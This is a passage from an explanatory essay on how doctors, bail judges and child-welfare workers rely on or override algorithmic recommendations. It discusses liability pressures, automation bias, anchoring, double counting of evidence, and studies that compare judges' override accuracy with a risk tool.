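These experiments measure jurors' reactions, but a penalty changes treatment only if doctors expect it and act on it. Some evidence suggests that doctors worry about lawsuits in general. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, fear of being sued was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of them. The survey didn't cover whether they recall patients they believe to be healthy because software flagged them. Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed studies, thinks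 radiologists already have an incentive to agree with the software. He told Penn State that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". However, neither study observed radiologists at work.

### Errors that nobody notices

The dose experiment found the same penalty in both directions, but it was designed so that every error harmed someone and was discovered. In screening and bail decisions, one kind of error is much easier to see than the other.

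When a missed cancer grows and the patient eventually learns of it, someone can go back to the old scan and find the tumour. Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once an expert points out an abnormality, even lay jurors can see it, and they then find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was foreseeable, makes this harder still. In data from Cook County, Illinois, that Berlin published in 1995, most radiology lawsuits alleged a missed diagnosis. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that most claims against radiologists in the United Kingdom likewise concerned a missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumour.

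Diagnostic software can make a missed finding even easier to prove. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently record the AI's findings on the stored images. A lawyer could then show the jury the mark that the radiologist saw and dismissed.

By contrast, a patient who has an unnecessary follow-up scan usually goes home relieved. She has lost time and perhaps sleep, and someone has paid for the scan, but she has little reason to sue. Bernstein worries that this will lead to more defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves.

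Needless detention is even harder to detect, because no follow-up test reveals the mistake. But if a released defendant commits a serious crime, his name is in the police report and the name of the judge who released him is in the court file.

The penalty is therefore likely to be substantial for taking the risky action when the safe one is recommended, and close to zero for the reverse. A radiologist who faced such a penalty would recall more of the patients the software flagged but treat the others as before. Her decisions would then become less informative mainly for flagged patients. If she recalled a patient whose scan the software had cleared, a colleague could still infer that she had seen something worrying.

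### The American Medical Association's proposal

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants claims to fall on manufacturers and vendors. If a hospital, insurer or other organisation requires doctors to use a product, the AMA thinks that organisation should be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that a framework the AMA published in October had already divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and had targeted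 the contract clauses that vendors use to pass on the cost of claims.

The proposal addresses a real difficulty. In the AMA's example, software makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check the information it used. But this kind of liability protection could increase the deviation penalty. If a new law blocked every claim over a bleed that the software had also missed, but still allowed claims over ignored warnings, the gap in the brain-bleed case would grow from 23 points to almost 73.

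The outcome would depend on how legislators wrote the law. Most diagnostic software is meant to advise a doctor who makes the final decision, so a considered override could count as using it as intended. Even then, the shield might not help a doctor who wrongly dismissed a correct warning, because the software would not have caused the injury. To avoid adding to the penalty for disagreeing, a law would have to protect careful decisions whether or not they matched the advice.

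Demanding performance data would probably reduce the penalty for disagreeing with an algorithm. The mock juries were more lenient when they knew figures such as how often a product raises false alarms, and a radiologist's lawyer can present these figures only if someone has measured them and made them available.

### Judges before an election

If public scrutiny creates a penalty for judges, it should be greatest just before an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared bail judges who were up for reelection in 2017 with colleagues who weren't. Shortly before the election, the judges facing voters became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. A judge learns nothing new about a defendant from an approaching election, so the change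 most likely came from the consequences she expected to face for a mistake.

It is less clear that the change came from a penalty for disagreeing with the tool. A judge who became more afraid of releasing anyone would also follow more recommendations to detain. The finding would be stronger evidence of such a penalty if judges' decisions changed much less for equally risky defendants whom the tool recommended releasing.

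Pretrial misconduct barely changed before the election, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny doesn't make judges use algorithms more effectively. If the additional detentions had mostly stopped people who would have missed court or committed crimes, misconduct should have fallen. But the study could have missed a modest fall because it had few relevant cases. Judges facing reelection handled only 9,513 of the 38,953 hearings over nearly three years, and the tool recommended detention in a fifth of their hearings, or roughly 170 per quarter.

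Over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained about 12% of those it recommended releasing, according to the online appendix by Angelova and colleagues. Releasing defendants against the tool's recommendation was therefore far more common than detaining them against it, although a heavy penalty that fell mainly on such releases would have made them rare. Either these judges thought the tool was much too strict, or the penalty they faced outside election season was too small to stop most of the releases they wanted to make.

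Publicity may also affect judges unequally. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* offers suggestive evidence that judges whose overrides turn out badly react more strongly to highly salient events than judges whose overrides turn out well.

Interviews suggest that some judges follow scores to save time. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four American criminal courts in 2022 and 2023 and watched 50 hours of bond hearings. According to techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), the judges told him that they used the scores to get through lower-stakes cases quickly. Voters and reporters are least likely to notice a mistake in such cases, so saving time explains the judges' reliance on scores there better than fear of blame does.

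## Other ways advice displaces a person's own information

A judge who uses a score to get through minor cases quickly may miss information in the file. Another judge may read the whole file but start from the score and adjust it too little, or count a fact twice because the score already reflects it. These problems arise even without a penalty for deviating from the score, so protecting people from blame would not solve them.

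### Automation bias in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began with pilots, as flight computers took over navigation and fault diagnosis. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which they could wrongly rely on the automation. They defined automation bias as the errors people make when they rely on the computer's cues instead of searching carefully for information themselves.

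The psychologist Linda Skitka measured the effect with students. In the first of five studies she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

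The aid failed to announce six events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of them, compared with 2.44 for students with it (errors of omission). Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Even so, the aid improved their overall results. The middle row of the table is the last row minus the first.

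| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

A student who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right, and the aided group did barely better. If the aided students had kept the aid's help on those 88 events and their own alertness on the other 12, they would have got about 95 right. The aid improved their decisions, but it also made them lose most of the possible gain from combining its advice with their own alertness.

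The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In a second study, Skitka found that neither adding a crew member nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction made a difference. Telling students about the two kinds of error beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

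### Evidence that goes unread, unbelieved or unnoticed

A student who followed a wrong instruction might not have looked at the gauges, or might have looked and still believed the aid. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with a written scenario based on a 1992 flight-simulator study. An aircraft's computer reports a fire in the first engine, while the gauges show the second is failing, and the pilot must shut one down. Seventy students made this choice 18 times, and each time they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

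Students who had both pieces of evidence in front of them therefore weighed them sensibly, which suggests that those in the simulator had mostly failed to look. The inference is limited because the scenario gave exact reliabilities, whereas a judge isn't told that a defence lawyer's account is, say, 80% likely to be right. A judge who has to guess that figure might still discount the account.

A log of what people check gives more direct evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Its readings stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them, so the computer recorded every check. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid, and most of those people had not checked all the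 readings they needed to verify it. But Manzey and colleagues concluded that some operators made errors because they saw the contradictory readings and discounted them, or opened the readings without taking them in. A hospital's record that a doctor opened a laboratory result therefore doesn't prove that she used it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and explained automation bias as a problem of attention. It linked the bias to complacency, the insufficient monitoring of an automated system that appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. The students with the joystick were in that position, and so is a judge with a crowded court list, but a doctor considering one difficult case in a quiet office is not. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that complacency is often too easy an explanation, because the effect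 of a computer's help also depends on the case, the person's skill and the tool's design. For example, a conscientious radiologist could miss an unmarked tumour because the software's marks drew her eye elsewhere.

### Starting from the score

Anchoring is the tendency to estimate a quantity by starting from a number already in view and adjusting it too little. Suppose a judge would put a defendant's risk at 30% from the file alone, the tool's estimate is 60%, and the right combination of the two is 45%, whichever she sees first. She may come down only to 55% if she sees the tool's estimate first, and go up only to 35% if she reads the file first. If she detains defendants whose risk is above 50%, she would detain him in the first case and release him in the second, on the same evidence.

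Experiments on recidivism predictions offer mixed evidence that people anchor on a score when they see it before making their own judgment. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked members of the public, recruited online, to predict whether offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. Some participants saw the tool's estimate with the offender's description, while others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer. Those who answered first ended up significantly closer to the estimate, the opposite of what anchoring would produce, and the two groups were about equally accurate. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, however, people who committed to an answer first predicted more accurately.

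Both results may depend on how participants read the cases. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants spent a median of ten seconds on each case, and no one was jailed because of their answers. Participants may also treat a score shown in a separate second step as new information that calls for a revision, whereas the same score shown beside a description is one item among several. The study is therefore weak evidence about how judges behave, but it shows that asking people for their own judgement first does not always stop them from relying on the score.

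The participants moved their risk estimates substantially towards the tool's, but they rarely changed a yes-or-no prediction to match it. Tracking only adherence in this experiment would have missed most of the tool's influence on what people believed.

### Counting the same facts twice

Correlation neglect is treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. For example, a radiologist who suspects cancer because of a dense patch may feel much surer when the software gives the patch a high score. If the software relied on the same features of the image, its score adds less evidence than she thinks.

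The size of the mistake is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a number that reflects its strength. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, so the odds start at 1 to 999. A doctor and a tool each flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy ones, so a flag from either multiplies the odds by 70. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. Two independent flags multiply the odds by 4,900 and raise the chance to 83.1%. But if the tool's flag rests on exactly the same evidence as the doctor's, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%, though a doctor who missed the connection would put it at 83.1%.

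Double counting can also outweigh evidence that only the human has. Suppose a quarter of defendants facing a certain charge would fail if released, so the odds are 1 to 3. One defendant's long record multiplies the odds by 4. The judge also learns that he has a steady job, which halves the odds and isn't among the tool's inputs. The tool's high score reflects only his record, so it shouldn't change her estimate once she has read the record. If she treats the score as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again.

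| What the judge knows | Record counted once | Record counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 4 to 3, or 57% | 16 to 3, or 84% |
| Record and job | 2 to 3, or 40% | 8 to 3, or 73% |

With a cutoff of 50%, a judge who counts the record once detains the defendant only if he has no job. A judge who counts it twice detains him either way, so her decision carries no information about the job, even though she heard about it, believed it and gave it the right weight. Double counting can also favour release, since a clean record counted twice could outweigh a worrying account of the arrest.

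Amin and colleagues split the effect of a tool on a person's accuracy into two parts:

Loss alone − loss with the tool = v(A | H) − E[L(δ*, δ̂)]

Loss is the average error, measured for example by squaring the gap between an estimate and the truth. The term v(A | H) is the marginal value of the tool's information, which is the improvement a person with private information H could get by using the tool's signal A perfectly. The last term, a behavioural penalty, measures how far the person's actual estimate, δ̂, falls from the best estimate available from both sources, δ*. Unlike the deviation penalty, which is something the person fears, it is a loss of accuracy. In the bail example, the best estimate for the defendant with a job was 40% and the judge's was 73%, a gap of 0.33, which contributes about 0.11 to the penalty when squared. The tool makes the person less accurate on average whenever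 the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

The result depends on overlap, the share of the tool's evidence that the person already has. In the model, the person and the tool each average pieces of evidence from a common pool, and the person treats the two averages as independent. Precision measures how good a source is, and a source of precision 2 is worth two independent sources of precision 1. The thresholds below follow from the paper's formulas if the person's own evidence and the background knowledge anyone would start from each have a precision of 1.

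| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with the tool does best | Tool alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | never | tool's precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (67%) | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When overlap is below one half, the tool brings more new evidence than old, and even a weak tool helps someone who double counts. Above one half, a weak tool makes that person's decisions worse. Above a second boundary, 75% with these numbers, the person using the tool never outperforms whichever of the two does better alone. In every row, a good enough tool does best by itself, but only because the person keeps double counting. Someone who allowed for the overlap would always gain from combining the two sources.

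It is hard to say which row describes a bail court. A judge who reads the criminal record has seen nearly all the facts behind a PSA score, which suggests high overlap. But the judge doesn't know how strongly each fact predicted failure in a very large set of past cases, and the score reflects that. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap to future work. Their thresholds apply to numerical estimates, not directly to a choice between detention and release. They do cite evidence that professionals neglect correlation, including an experiment with radiologists.

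### When advice ends the search for evidence

Advice can displace a person's own information even when the person makes no mistake. Gathering evidence takes time and effort, and a score may make further evidence seem not worth gathering. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a rational person who receives advice, decides how much more evidence to gather by weighing its benefit against the time and effort it takes, and then acts. However, they measure decision quality only by the expected payoff of the final action, much as a patient cares about getting the right treatment and not about how long the doctor spent on it.

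Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower expected decision quality if there are only two possible states of the world, such as "would fail" and "would not fail". Suppose a judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of failure and investigates until she is 80% sure either way. Without advice, she is right 80% of the time. If a score moves her estimate to 30% or 70%, she investigates less but still continues until she is 80% sure. If it moves her estimate to 10% or 90%, she stops at once and is right 90% of the time. Advice never leaves her less sure than she would have been without it.

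This guarantee fails with three states. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be a mild case (probability 0.3), a severe case (0.1) or someone whom treatment would harm (0.6). Treatment is worth 1, 3 and −3 respectively, and not treating is worth 0. Without advice, the doctor gathers a moderate amount of evidence, and the expected payoff of her decision is 0.364. If a tool identifies severe cases with certainty, she treats those patients. Any other patient has a one-third chance of being a mild case and a two-thirds chance of being harmed by treatment, so she doesn't treat, and she finds no further evidence worth gathering. The expected payoff falls to 0.300, a drop of 17.6%.

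The same model gives the number of patients of each kind whom she treats.

| Patients per 1,000 | Value of treating each | Treated without the tool | Treated with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mild cases | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| 100 severe cases | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| 600 who would be harmed | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Total value | | 364 | 300 |

The tool finds 14 more severe cases and prevents nine harmful treatments, but 133 mild cases go untreated. The doctor used to find the mild cases while looking for severe ones. Once the tool has determined which cases are severe, she would gain at most a benefit of 1 for a third of the remaining patients by continuing to look, which is not worth the effort of telling them apart. Her decisions now match the tool's recommendation every time, and nobody can learn from them which of the other patients were mild cases.

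Whether the tool has done harm depends on whose time or money went into gathering evidence. The doctor previously spent 0.244 per patient on it, so her result after subtracting that amount rises from 0.120 to 0.300. If she was spending her own unpaid time, she gains and patients lose. If the hospital paid for the tests and could use the money to treat other people, the tool may be worth having. Chen and colleagues chose the numbers to prove that harm is possible, and they have no data on how often doctors stop gathering evidence in this way.

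For bail, the result for two states is reassuring only if the sole question is whether the defendant would fail. A judge who cares about both missed court dates and new arrests faces four possible combinations. The guarantee also depends on the paper's assumption that the effort of gathering evidence depends on how much it reduces uncertainty, so the same test takes less effort when the person is already fairly sure. But a file that takes ten minutes to read takes that long whatever the judge believes beforehand. Suppose she is right half the time without the file and 95% of the time with it, and reading it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 30 errors in 100 cases. Without a tool, the file prevents 45 errors, so she reads it. If she would be right 80% of the time using a score alone, the file would prevent only 15 more. She stops reading files, and her accuracy falls from 95% to 80%,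 even though there are only two states and she has acted rationally.

When a diagnosis has several candidates, the danger depends on their stakes as well as their number. Chen and colleagues show that, under a standard cost formula, advice is safe if the doctor only has to name the right condition and every correct answer is worth the same. It is also safe with three conditions of unequal importance, but it can fail with four. In their example, three serious categories are worth 30 each and a routine one is worth 5. Advice that makes the routine category look more likely leads the doctor to give less attention to telling the serious ones apart, though quality falls by only about 0.6%. Quality fell further in the treatment example because mild and severe cases needed the same action and the tool identified only the severe ones. A hospital should check its own tools for this pattern. For instance,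 if a sepsis alert does not go off, a doctor may stop looking for a milder infection that also needs antibiotics.

Chen and colleagues prove that wherever some advice would do harm, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. In the treatment example, a tool informative enough to identify all three kinds of patient would leave the doctor nothing to search for, and she would treat everyone correctly.

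### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can rarely tell from the final decision alone which cause is responsible, so they need to record what people believed, what they checked and when they saw the score.

Even these records can be misleading. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 40% and detains him may fear the consequences of disagreeing with the tool, or may have a low cutoff for detention. Fogliato and colleagues found that participants often predicted rearrest when they considered it well under 50% likely. It is therefore more useful to compare cases in which the same judge states the same probability but the tool recommends different actions. People may also adjust their stated probability afterwards to justify their decision.

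A drop in checking can also have more than one cause. A penalty for deviating from the tool can reduce checking, because a judge who will follow the tool whatever the lawyer says has no reason to listen. If the penalty is the cause, she should check more when nobody can trace the decision to her. If the cause is the time checking takes, she should check more when the evidence is quicker to obtain, and if it is inattention, when she has fewer other tasks.

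| Cause | Trace it leaves | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation penalty | The stated probability is sound, but the action shifts towards the recommendation | Cases with the same stated probability and opposite recommendations |
| Inattention | Contradictory evidence goes unopened, or the person opens it and can't recall it | Checks and missed problems with and without the tool, at busy and quiet times |
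| Anchoring | The same facts lead to different estimates depending on what came first | Score shown before or after the file, in random order |
| Double counting | Stated probabilities are too extreme when the score and the person's evidence share facts | Stated probabilities against actual outcomes, for scores based on shared and on separate facts |
| Stopped search | The person orders fewer tests or spends less time, but weighs properly whatever she does gather | Tests and time with and without the tool, when evidence is cheap and when it is costly |

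## Testing whether human overrides carry useful information

When people defer to a tool, useful information is lost only if they know something the tool doesn't. An obvious test is to count how many of their overrides turn out well, though in bail this doesn't work for overrides that lead to detention.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge releases a defendant, the court later learns whether he missed a hearing or was arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. But nobody finds out whether a defendant she detains would have committed misconduct if released. This is the problem of selective outcomes.

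Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 people. The tool would also release 80, but 10 of them are people she detained.

| Who would release them | People | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge and tool | 70 | 7 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 3 |
| Only the tool | 10 | unknown |
| Neither | 10 | unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 10 missed court or were arrested, a misconduct rate of 12.5%. A raw comparison would estimate the tool's rate from the people on its list whose outcomes are known, which gives 7 out of 70, or 10%, and makes the judge look worse. But if 5 of the 10 people she detained against the tool's advice would have missed court or been arrested, the tool's true rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%, and she is better. If only one of them would have, the tool's rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, and she is worse. The raw comparison is the same in both cases, so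 it most underrates judges who correctly detain people the tool would release.

A randomized trial doesn't solve this. In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not see what defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in such missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

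A fair test has to compare the judge and the tool at the same release rate. A judge who releases half of all defendants will probably see less misconduct than one who releases nine in ten, even if she is no better at telling who is risky.

### An early comparison with judges working alone

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addressed both difficulties by using courts' nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In its simulations, an algorithm that chose whom to jail could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

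The study compared an algorithm with judges who decided without one. A judge who predicts badly on her own might still make good overrides when she has a score, because she then only needs to spot the exceptions. Testing this possibility requires data on judges who already use a tool.

### Comparing judge and tool at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, uses such data from 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges received a report with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new arrests. The tool recommended detention when the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in 16% of cases. Judges usually decided from the report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes.

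The method relies on the city assigning each defendant to whichever judge is on duty, which makes the assignment as good as random among people arrested at about the same time. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of risky and safe defendants, so differences in the judges' results come from their decisions.

The researchers next estimate what the misconduct rate would be if the court released everyone at or below a given score. If a judge released all of these defendants, the researchers could use the misconduct rate among them. If no judge did, they plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, draw a line through the points and extend it to a 100% release rate. In this invented example, each judge has 1,000 defendants at or below the cutoff.

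| Judge | Released | Misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| B | 800 | 88 | 11% |
| C | 900 | 108 | 12% |
| Line extended to full release | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

Suppose 80% of all the court's defendants score at or below this cutoff. A court that released exactly those people would have a release rate of 80% and a misconduct rate of 13%. Repeating this calculation at other cutoffs gives the tool's misconduct rate at other release rates, and straight lines connect the resulting points.

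Each judge can then be compared with the tool at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of all her defendants and 15% of those she releases miss court or are arrested, she does 2 percentage points worse than the tool, whose rate would be 13%. If she differed from the tool only in how strict she was, her misconduct rate would match the tool's at the same release rate. A gap appears only if she ranks defendants differently. Because chance also affects each judge's results, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang adjust for it before estimating what share of judges do better or worse than the tool.

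### Most judges did worse than the tool

The judges overrode 18% of recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. On average, their misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than the tool's at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the true share could plausibly be as low as 40%.

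A rough calculation from the study's averages shows where the loss comes from. In a typical 100 cases, judges release about 9 people who would be detained under the tool's recommendations and detain about 10 who would be released. About 29% of those 9 commit misconduct, compared with about 14% of the people judges release in line with the tool. For the judges to match the tool, about 27% of the 10 people they detain would have to be people who would have committed misconduct if released, roughly twice the rate among similar people they release.

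Strict and lenient judges had about the same misconduct rates among the people they released. If judges could spot danger that well, the stricter ones should have had clearly lower rates. The average rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and extrapolating to a court that released everybody gives 14.7%. Releasing everybody would still increase the number of people who missed court or were arrested, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

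These results depend on extending the line to defendants whom few judges release. If those defendants are far more dangerous than the trend suggests, the results make the tool look better than it is. Without any assumptions about the missing outcomes, the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. When compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm, 95% of judges did worse.

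These figures come from a September 2023 working paper. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the study online in 2025, with the same 90%/10% split in the abstract.

Research in other fields has mostly found similar results. The working paper cites a study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires, and another in which most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. It also cites a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

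### What the better judges used

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang divided judges into a stronger and a weaker group to find out why some did better. The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Years of experience made no significant difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

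The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores, and treated the facts in its formula in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, which showed how the judges would have done if they had applied their usual habits mechanically. Both groups would have done slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges' real decisions were better than this mechanical version and the weaker judges' were worse, which suggests that private information improved the stronger judges' decisions but harmed those of the weaker judges.

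Some of that information was in the pretrial report. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings that do predict it, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant threatened a victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

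The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard a case in which somebody else was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed.

These differences account for only part of the gap, since even a model that included the private information in the reports explained only about 1 of the weaker group's 3.5 points. The stronger judges may also have prevented misconduct as well as predicted it. They set money bail less often and were 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of their apparent skill at choosing whom to release is skill at setting the conditions of release.

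### What the misconduct rate leaves out

A judge may override an algorithm for a good reason unrelated to misconduct. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of misconduct, but one of them would lose his job and leave his children without a carer if he were detained. A judge who detains only the other man does less harm, yet her expected misconduct rate is the same as if she had chosen between them by tossing a coin. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that individual decisions are especially valuable when they rest on relevant information, including morally relevant information, that is not readily available to an algorithm.

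In the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, the law rules this reason out because it allows judges to consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but when the researchers weighted each kind by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

Concern for racial fairness doesn't seem to explain the results either. Among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the tool, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. The researchers also compared judges with the tool within groups defined by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

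Some judges may still have quietly taken defendants' jobs and families into account. But it is hard to see what legitimate aim would lead a judge to detain more people because of a stranger's crime. The objection is stronger in sentencing, where judges can legitimately pursue several aims, so a similar comparison based only on reoffending could not show whether judges who depart from Virginia's sentencing recommendations are making mistakes.

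### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information than the bail judges. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. A fault made the tool read some records as zero, so some displayed scores were wrong, more often too low than too high. According to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the fault lasted until February 2019 and the workers didn't know about it. But they could look up the correct records, and they spent an average of 25 to 35 minutes on each call and its report.

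De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with corrected ones calculated later. For displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers treated calls with similar displayed scores differently, which they would not have done if they had followed the tool blindly.

| Displayed score | Calls investigated | Investigated calls that led to services |
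|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

The workers used the tool's scores and still responded to evidence that the scores had missed. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the calls that the corrected scores put in the highest-risk group, up from 58%.

The workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. In a longer paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) point out that the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low may also have been at higher risk in ways that came across on the phone. A worker who responded to the call would then have corrected the tool's mistake without knowing about it. What the worker heard would still be useful private information, but it gives less assurance that workers would catch a fault when there is no clue in the call.

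Selective outcomes are a problem here too. Social workers offer services only after an investigation, so nobody knows how many of the families that the hotline turned away needed help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang note in an earlier draft of their paper that the hotline study therefore can't measure how much human discretion changed the accuracy of decisions.

The two studies are compatible because they test different abilities. The hotline study shows that people can make up for bad data when they have the records and time to read them. For example, a hotline worker can see that the county has investigated a family five times even if the tool counted no investigations. The bail study covers every kind of override, and most of those had no faulty score to correct. The tool has usually counted a defendant's past arrests correctly, and the judge has to guess from a short report whether a stranger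 will come to court.

Many of the hotline workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova found that these experienced workers followed the displayed scores less closely than newer workers did, but found no evidence that the experienced workers were better at compensating for wrong scores.

### What poor overrides suggest about over-reliance

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a strong penalty for deviating from the recommendation makes overrides rare, and the few that remain are usually right. By contrast, the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations to detain, and their overrides made decisions less accurate. This is evidence against strong over-reliance in that city, where judges more often erred by following the tool too little.

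How often judges override the algorithm is better evidence of a penalty for overriding than how accurate their overrides are. The model predicts accurate overrides only if judges interpret their own evidence correctly. An overconfident judge could face a heavy penalty and still make bad overrides, but the penalty should at least make overrides uncommon.

The judges may still have faced a weaker penalty for disagreeing with the recommendation. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, so the judges responded to the tool. But the new-arrest score in their report also rose from 5 to 6 at that point. They may have been reacting to the higher score, to the penalty, or to both. Pressure can also vary over time. Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing reelection followed more recommendations to detain.

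The hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn away a call if the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more. They still investigated only 66% of the calls it flagged, so this rule did not prevent overrides, but it may have discouraged some justified ones. The 2022 analysis found weak evidence that workers were more likely to investigate a call when the flag appeared by mistake, and that those investigations led to services less often. There were only 41 such calls, too few to be sure.

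The result for one city's judges does not settle the question elsewhere, for instance in Kentucky, where Albright found signs of a related incentive. Within the mid-Atlantic city, the effect of deferring to the tool would depend on the judge. If the weaker group of judges had always followed the tool's ranking while keeping their own release rates, the misconduct rate among defendants they released would have fallen by 3.5 points. For the stronger group, it would have risen by 1.5 points, because those judges would have ignored useful private information.

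## Measuring over-reliance in practice

Frequent overrides, like those of the mid-Atlantic bail judges, are evidence against strong over-reliance. But people may follow a tool because they agree with its recommendations, so a high adherence rate isn't evidence of over-reliance.

### Two readers with almost the same adherence

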